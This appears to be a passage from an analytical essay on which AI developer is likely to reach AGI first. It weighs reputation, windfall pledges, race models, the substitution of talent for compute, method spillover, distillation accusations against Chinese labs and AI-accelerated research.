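The clearest case of customers choosing on moral grounds came in early 2026. In February Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). A campaign called QuitGPT also criticized OpenAI's close ties to American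 politics (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*).

Neither article reports how many people switched. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026, but it was already growing fast before the dispute, so most of the increase probably had other causes. The users who left seem to have objected to military work and political connections, and may not have considered which company should build AGI.

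### Rivals that step aside

A rival's decision to give way could help a developer much more than a few extra recruits or customers. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a "common good principle" that developers could adopt early. The reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarizes the principle as saying that people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Agreement is easier before anyone knows who stands to gain the most.

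OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

According to the December 2025 compute estimates, if OpenAI had let Anthropic use all its compute, Anthropic would have had 2.93 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. With compute quadrupling each year, Anthropic would have gone from two and a half months behind Google DeepMind in compute to more than five months ahead.

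OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is to AGI. In September 2026, when Brockman spoke of the AGI era and Anthropic's best model was level with OpenAI's on one index, the two companies kept competing. OpenAI could say the clause didn't apply because no rival was closer to AGI than it was, and a company near the front can nearly always make that claim.

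The promise to stop competing has also become less prominent in OpenAI's public statements. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he doesn't promise to stop competing. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That conclusion may go too far, since the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026.

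### Pledging the profits

A developer might earn more trust with a commitment that a court could enforce. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies pledge to donate part of any extremely large future profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion would owe 1% of $2.41 trillion plus 20% of $2.32 trillion, or about $488 billion.

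The researchers argue that signing would send "a meaningful signal" of support for broadly beneficial AI. They also stress that the pledge costs little at first. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. (Recalculating from their assumptions gives closer to $1 billion, but the point is the same.)

These two advantages conflict. Signing the pledge is evidence of trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy company would be less willing to sign, and a company that doubts it will ever have to pay can sign whatever its intentions. The pledge would be more convincing from a developer that expects to reach AGI within a few years, because that developer would expect to pay more and sooner, but it also has the most to lose by signing.

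*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models how the pledge would affect rivals. Each developer can speed up by giving up some safety. The probability that the leader's AI avoids a disaster is s, and Δ is how far the leader is ahead of the second-placed developer in capability. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

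The second-placed developer can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can be only as safe as it can afford to be without tempting the follower to overtake, which is the point where the two payoffs are equal:

s = Δ / e

If Δ is 0.2 and enmity, e, is 0.8, the leader's AI has a 25% chance of avoiding disaster. Now suppose every developer pledges half the prize to good causes, and rates its enmity toward those causes at only 0.2. Effective enmity falls to 0.44. Because the developers mind losing less, they race less desperately, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%.

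The model supports the idea that trust can make a race less intense, but not that trust determines who wins. When developers know one another's capabilities, the most capable one wins with or without the pledge. The model also gives all developers the same level of enmity toward one another, whereas the benevolence argument depends on rivals trusting one developer more than the rest.

### Reputations that developers haven't earned

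A developer can have a reputation for benevolence without deserving it. Nobody can check in advance how a company will behave once it has AGI, and the company can rewrite its promises before then. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. Altman's principles allow for more changes, though he promises to be open about when and why they happen. Sutskever's email is another example, since he valued openness for recruiting while expecting OpenAI to give it up later.

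A supporter can accept all this and still think reputation decides the race, because even an undeserved reputation brings in recruits and money for as long as people believe it. It's harder to say how long that would be. Employees see how a company divides its compute and whether it keeps its promises, so a good reputation is probably harder to fake among researchers than among customers. Leike's departure from OpenAI fits this. But the loss of trust didn't cripple OpenAI, which still had more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025, a year and a half after he left.

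Outsiders can learn more from decisions that go against a developer's interests. Anthropic lost federal customers when it refused the government's terms. A company that only wanted to look principled would have had a reason to avoid that loss. Even this evidence is imperfect, because the refusal also won Anthropic some of ChatGPT's users.

### When every group trusts itself most

Almost any group can decide that it should be the one to build AGI. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to be first. In 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let him become a dictator himself.

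Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and later founded his own AI company. Anthropic's founders left because they distrusted OpenAI's priorities, and Sutskever eventually left to start Safe Superintelligence. Distrust of one developer had helped to create four more. Each new developer competes for the same researchers and chips, and its progress gives the others a reason to hurry. If all of them think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, e is close to 1 in Bova and colleagues' model, and the leader can take very few safety precautions if it is to stay ahead.

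Altman has acknowledged the problem. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", as Desmarais reports. His solution is to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. But OpenAI has to build the technology before it can share it, so his solution gives the company no reason to slow down or let a rival go first.

The same history supports part of the benevolence argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted it, and about five years after they started the company, its model ranked first in Epoch AI's general ranking. Few other motives have led so many leading researchers to change companies at once. But a recruit who fears AGI can now choose among several developers that all promise to build it safely, so no single developer gets the full benefit of that fear.

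Bova and colleagues propose a pledge that developers could use to try to escape the race. It would take effect only when every competitor had signed, so nobody would have to give up an advantage alone. They find that developers gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. However, a company that had just won the race to AGI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings to enforce the pledge, so its rivals would have to trust it to pay.

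## Whether talent can make up for less compute

Sutskever thinks a small laboratory with the right idea can compete with much richer rivals, while Epoch AI's essay on poorer developers concludes that better methods probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Much of this disagreement is about how far researchers can replace chips in the search for better methods.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily a producer can use more of one input in place of another. Pilots and aircraft have an elasticity near zero, because an airline with spare pilots still can't carry more passengers without more planes. Butter from two dairies has a very high elasticity, because a baker can use either. A standard formula for research output Y is

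Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers, and a is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Below 1 the inputs are complements, so a shortage of either holds back the other, and above 1 they are substitutes.

Suppose developer A has K = 10 and L = 1, developer B has K = 1 and L = 3, and a is 0.5. An elasticity of 0.5 means that ρ is −1. For A, the sum in the brackets is 0.5/10 + 0.5/1 = 0.55, so its output is 1/0.55, or about 1.82.

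| Elasticity | Output of A (more compute) | Output of B (more researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.87 |

A is ahead in both cases, but B is much closer when the inputs are complements. When the elasticity is low, any developer with an unbalanced mix gets less out of its inputs, and A has too few researchers to make good use of its chips.

A low elasticity also limits B's output. At an elasticity of 0.5, B's output can never exceed 2, however many people it hires, while A could reach 2.14 by increasing its staff by 20%. At an elasticity of 2 there is no limit, and B could match the enlarged A with 10.6 units of researchers. If the inputs are complements, a developer short of compute therefore gains little from further hiring, while a rival with more compute gains a lot.

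The limit is much higher when the elasticity is only slightly below 1. At an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress roughly 30-fold, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* At 0.5 with equal weights, the speedup is at most twofold.

These outputs depend on the units and the weight a. If one unit of compute meant ten times as many chips and a stayed at 0.5, A would have K = 1 and B would have K = 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, their outputs would be 1 and 0.19, a far larger gap for the same two companies. In the original units, lowering a to 0.2 would put B ahead at both elasticities.

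Measuring everything relative to the leader, so that the leader has K = 1 and L = 1, avoids arbitrary units. In these units, a equals the share of the leader's research spending that goes to compute, if the leader divides its money efficiently. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 59% and 75%, or about two-thirds (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025).

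### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity at leading AI developers. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They had no measure of how much research each company produced, so they looked at what it bought. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money should shift toward compute, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity σ:

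ln(K / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute goes with 2% more compute per employee.

This equation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make chips and researchers good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then redefined the compute input, because researchers need larger experiments to test ideas for larger models. They counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which in practice meant adding the company's training compute to the equation. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

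Both answers come from the same spending, with compute priced in two different ways. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as one would expect if they could easily use it in place of people. But models grew faster than calculations got cheaper, so the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive relative to people, which suggests that people were a poor replacement for it.

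The second version describes research more realistically. As Whitfill and Wu note, adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first version had been right. But the second version uses weaker data. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although this number is one of the inputs they were studying. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably helps explain why it fits 98% of the variation.

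The first estimate is unstable too. It drops to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would mean that chips and researchers are complements.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the gap in compute. The table shows how large a follower's research staff would need to be, as a multiple of the leader's, to match the leader's research output if compute has a weight of two-thirds. The last column uses the December 2025 estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's.

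| Elasticity | Basis | Staff needed with 10% of the leader's compute | Staff needed with 68% of the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.49 | Raw compute, since 2020 | 9 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, different prices | Several thousand times | 2.3 times |
| 0 | Near-frontier experiments | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The elasticity of substitution between talent and compute hardly matters for close rivals unless it is well below 1. To make up for having less compute, a close follower needs about twice the leader's staff, or staff who are about twice as productive. Growth on that scale is possible, since Anthropic more than doubled its research and engineering staff in a year. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, catching up through talent ranges from difficult to impossible, depending on the elasticity.

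The calculation treats a better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, but good researchers may also learn from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their second version as a multiplier, x, which they assume is constant. A team that can reliably predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from an experiment a thousandth of the size has an x of 1,000. If a follower's researchers could learn as much as the leader's from experiments a tenth of the size, they would make up for a tenfold gap in compute even at an elasticity of zero. In that case, a few people with unusually good judgement about experiments could be worth more than thousands of extra staff, though the leader can outbid the follower for them.

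### How developers spend their research compute

Developers' budgets suggest that they find experiments hard to replace. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced its released models.

| Developer | Yearly spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
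|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on this work, 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI figures cover 2024 and come from investor documents that included a projection for the final quarter. All the shares are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably made up a smaller share of the actual computing.

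A follower that can learn from the leader's successes should need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of its money on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Being behind doesn't seem to spare a developer most of the cost of experimenting, although three companies are too few to be confident of this.

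OpenAI appears to have become more dependent on experiments since then. Its spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. But budgets are only indirect evidence. They reflect what a company believes each input is worth, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company with plenty of chips might run thousands of experiments that a more careful team would skip.

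### Methods that work better at scale

A developer short of compute may also gain less from a good method. In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested cut compute 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

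Larger models accounted for most of the difference. Gundlach and his colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, a correction to how developers divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more data.

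Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better methods. By their figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew 63% a year, while the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. This implies that a developer with ten times its rival's compute gets about 2.2 times as much benefit from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

However, this doesn't lengthen the richer developer's lead in months. The gap between the two developers' models, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to do as well, widens from 10-fold to 22-fold, so the leader's model is better relative to its rival's. But the poorer developer also gains more from each chip it adds. If its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it reaches the richer developer's present level after about 20 months, whether both use LSTMs or both use transformers.

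Poorer developers could have more trouble finding such methods, because a method that pays off only in large models can look useless in a small experiment. In 2019 researchers tested multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, mainly on small models that had memory to spare. It became valuable only when models grew, according to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI (Josephson, 2025). Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found that three methods that work at any size together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient. Methods that depend on scale have brought gains of 10- to 50-fold or more.

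The evidence that the largest gains depend on scale is still thin. Josephson's team didn't test its methods at several model sizes, and nearly all the scale-dependent advances it found were either the transformer or designs derived from it. The transformer also accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and his colleagues reconstructed. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so they had to extrapolate a long way. Neither team studied the training methods behind reasoning models, and those methods may behave differently.

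### Discoveries made with few chips

Sutskever's claim that major discoveries need little compute has some support. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments for 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations, including the transformer, would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

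Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts, later tests on larger models and innovations that companies kept secret. They also show that the hardware used to develop these innovations roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A small developer such as MiniMax could still afford that. At $2 per chip-hour, its research budget would rent about 8,000 chips all year, enough for eight such experiments at once. OpenAI's 2024 budget would have paid for about 285 at once, so it could afford many more failures.

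Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubts that such experiments have to be close to full size. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that methods have kept improving even though few developers can do the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. This reply works for academics and start-ups, but a company like MiniMax can also run experiments of that size.

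DeepSeek is the main example of a company that found good methods with limited hardware. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek saved memory with its multi-head latent attention, used only part of the network for each word, and did some calculations at lower precision. It also developed GRPO, which trains reasoning models by comparing several attempts at the same problem instead of training a second model to judge them.

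Epoch AI's essay explains why scarcity might encourage this kind of work. A developer short of chips has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of compute, while a richer developer loses more money if the idea ruins a huge training run. But DeepSeek's example also partly supports the compute view, since Josephson finds that its most valuable innovations work best at scale. And the comparison with Meta covers only final training runs, not what DeepSeek spent on finding its methods, which may have been several times as much.

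Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better methods can also reduce the compute needed for the next round of experiments. A team that halves the compute needed to train a model can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. Whitfill and Wu assume that this gain disappears because the developer uses the same method to train a more capable model, and its experiments have to scale up with it. A follower may keep some of the gain if it is aiming for a level the leader has already reached, because its target stays fixed while its experiments need less compute.

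### What would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent model of AI research, leaves the full role of compute to future work.

A developer could test this most directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and comparing their results. Cunningham and his colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest replacing some of the staff with AI systems. Ho and Whitfill also favour assigning compute budgets at random, but warn that few organizations can afford to check whether the resulting methods work at full scale.

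A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But their answers would provide very little information about the elasticity, because the effect of a doubling doesn't vary much with it. For a developer with K = 1, L = 1 and a weight of 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the researchers, the increases would be 82% and 333%, but no manager has experienced such a change.

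Large, sudden changes in a developer's compute would be more informative, and several have happened recently. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic began renting SpaceX's data centres, which left SpaceXAI with fewer chips than it could have had. Researchers could compare how much training compute each company needed to reach a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after its compute changed. If SpaceXAI's methods kept improving at the same rate with fewer chips, that would support the talent view.

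None of these cases is a clean test. SpaceXAI gained Cursor's engineers at about the same time, Anthropic was hiring quickly, and much of the new capacity serves customers. All three companies also keep their training compute secret. An unexpected cut in compute at a company that kept its staff would be a better test. Chinese developers are the most likely to provide one, because a change in American export rules could suddenly reduce their chip supply. Several of them also publish enough about their models for outsiders to calculate the training compute.

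## Whether a lead grows or leaks away

A better method gives a developer an advantage only until its rivals have it too. If they learn it within a month, the researchers who found it have given their employer a month's lead, and after that the companies differ mainly in chips. Fast spillover, the spread of methods from one developer to another, therefore strengthens the case that compute decides who is first and weakens the cases for talent and data. But a lead might also help a developer extend it, as in Bostrom's argument. The first developer to automate AI research might then stay ahead even of rivals with more chips or better staff.

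### How methods reach rivals

When a developer publishes a paper or releases a model for anyone to download, every rival can study its methods at once. This helps rich developers as well as poor ones. Epoch AI notes in its essay on poorer developers that the largest companies still follow the academic literature. Companies can slow the spread of their methods by publishing less, as Google DeepMind did when it embargoed some papers.

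Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Some leave leading developers for smaller ones, such as OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, while others leave universities for the richest companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices, and Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay. Staff moves therefore probably spread methods faster among the leading American developers than from them to China.

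A rival can also imitate a result without being told how it works, because knowing that something is possible makes it worth trying. In 2021 a small team of academics built RoseTTAFold within seven months of seeing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, knowing only the broad outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, but Epoch AI estimates that the academics used about half as much compute.

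Reasoning models spread in the same way. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of them, in September 2024, and several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after the preview, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of unusual programming tasks. The essay, from Epoch AI, also reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. By contrast, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on those programming tasks. GPT-4 owed much of its strength to an expensive training run, which is harder for competitors to match than a new idea.

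A rival could close the gap quickly by stealing the weights of the leader's model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. At one byte each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could immediately run a model that took its owner months to train, and could train it further or use it to produce training data. But the weights don't include the training code or the know-how to build a successor, so one theft would close the gap only until the owner finished its next model.

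### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, needs no inside information. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. That model can then learn from worked solutions to problems it would rarely have solved by trial and error. In the original form of the technique, it also learns what probability the stronger model gave to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so their models learn less from each answer.

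DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
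| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7B model, with a fifth of R1's active parameters, kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and GPQA. The MATH score alone would therefore make the gap look nearly closed. Distillation used about 4 billion tokens of training data, less than a thousandth of a large training set.

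The evidence is weaker for broader abilities. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini seems to have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The smaller model does noticeably worse on some tests, however. Epoch AI guesses from cases like these that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. The follower would still have to build training environments and train its model in them, because copied answers alone don't seem to produce reasoning that works across many kinds of task.

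### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three developers used resellers because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' requests. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers by a set of rules, which would have given it examples and scores to train on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

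Later in the year, Anthropic made a further accusation in a letter to American lawmakers, attributing 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, Lawfare reports. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the larger figures Anthropic published in September.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
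|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Other American organizations have made similar claims. In a February memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Earlier in September, the FBI and two other American security agencies had named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

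China's Ministry of Commerce called the American government's claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, answered that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". The state-run Global Times quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the American developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

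In reply, Tian defends distillation in general but doesn't explain the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced them through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It hasn't given outsiders enough evidence to check this, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The counts also don't show how many answers were used in training.

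The size of the campaigns gives a rough idea of what they could have achieved. Nathan Lambert has suggested an estimate of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have collected 1.5 billion tokens in the campaign Anthropic reported in February, less than half the amount it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax would have collected over 100 billion, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and Alibaba about 1.5 trillion. The February figures therefore do little to explain why DeepSeek's models were good, but the later ones are large enough to matter for several companies.

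Anthropic's countermeasures may test how much Chinese progress depends on Claude. In October the company said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90–99%. If Chinese developers depend on Claude as much as Anthropic claims, their models should fall further behind over the following year, unless they switch to distilling another company's models.

### Why followers are only months behind

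The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in 2026, little changed from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind.

Shared improvements in methods cut the expected lag to about 11 months. Distillation could explain most of the remaining difference between the expected and actual lag if it let each of the follower's chips do the work of about four. But the result depends on the multiplier assumed for distillation, since the expected lag would be nearly six months with a multiplier of three and two and a half months with a multiplier of six.

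The compute gap may also be smaller than tenfold. The legal website Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, roughly a fivefold gap. With shared methods, that gap would produce a lag of about eight months, close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed American ones on average since 2023. If those figures are right, distillation may have had little effect. But Epoch AI's chip count puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. A share that small would predict a much longer lag than the one observed, and distillation or something else would have to explain the difference.

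The four-month figure may also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity and by about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Both tests are narrower than the general index, but the longer lags are consistent with the suspicion that followers train with the best-known benchmarks in mind.

Counting from release dates also makes followers look closer to the leader than they are, because the model they match may no longer be the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took 3.4 months to match GPT-5.4. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, and by then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. The leader's unreleased models may be even further ahead.

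A follower can stay close by copying the leader but can't overtake it that way, because the leader has to produce something before anyone can copy it. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up may take longer than the current lead because the follower would have less left to copy as it got closer, and would have to make more of the discoveries itself.

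Spillovers among the leading companies affect who reaches AGI first more than spillovers to China do. If Anthropic really needed only two weeks to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method, even a brilliant discovery gains a leading company very little time over the others, and an advantage in compute lasts longer.

### Models that speed up research

Automating AI research could reverse this. Developers already use their models to write code, propose experiments and fix training runs. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI reported about this in 2026, but the figures measure quite different things.

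- **Productivity:** Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. This is their own judgement, from a survey in the documentation of Claude Mythos Preview.
- **Code:** Each Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More lines don't necessarily mean more progress.
- **Research decisions:** Anthropic compared its models' choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.
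- **Compute:** OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.

None of these figures comes from an outside check. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them, and a 2025 study by Joel Becker and others found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved much since then, but nobody has published a comparable experiment inside a leading developer. On set tasks, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimize a program, but still do poorly on complex debugging.

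### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any more staff or chips. They break it into three effects. More capable models help a developer do more research, the research makes its algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next models more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if a small improvement comes back larger after passing through all three:

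return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the first term as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research had both grown about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the last term, the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise a developer's research output by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

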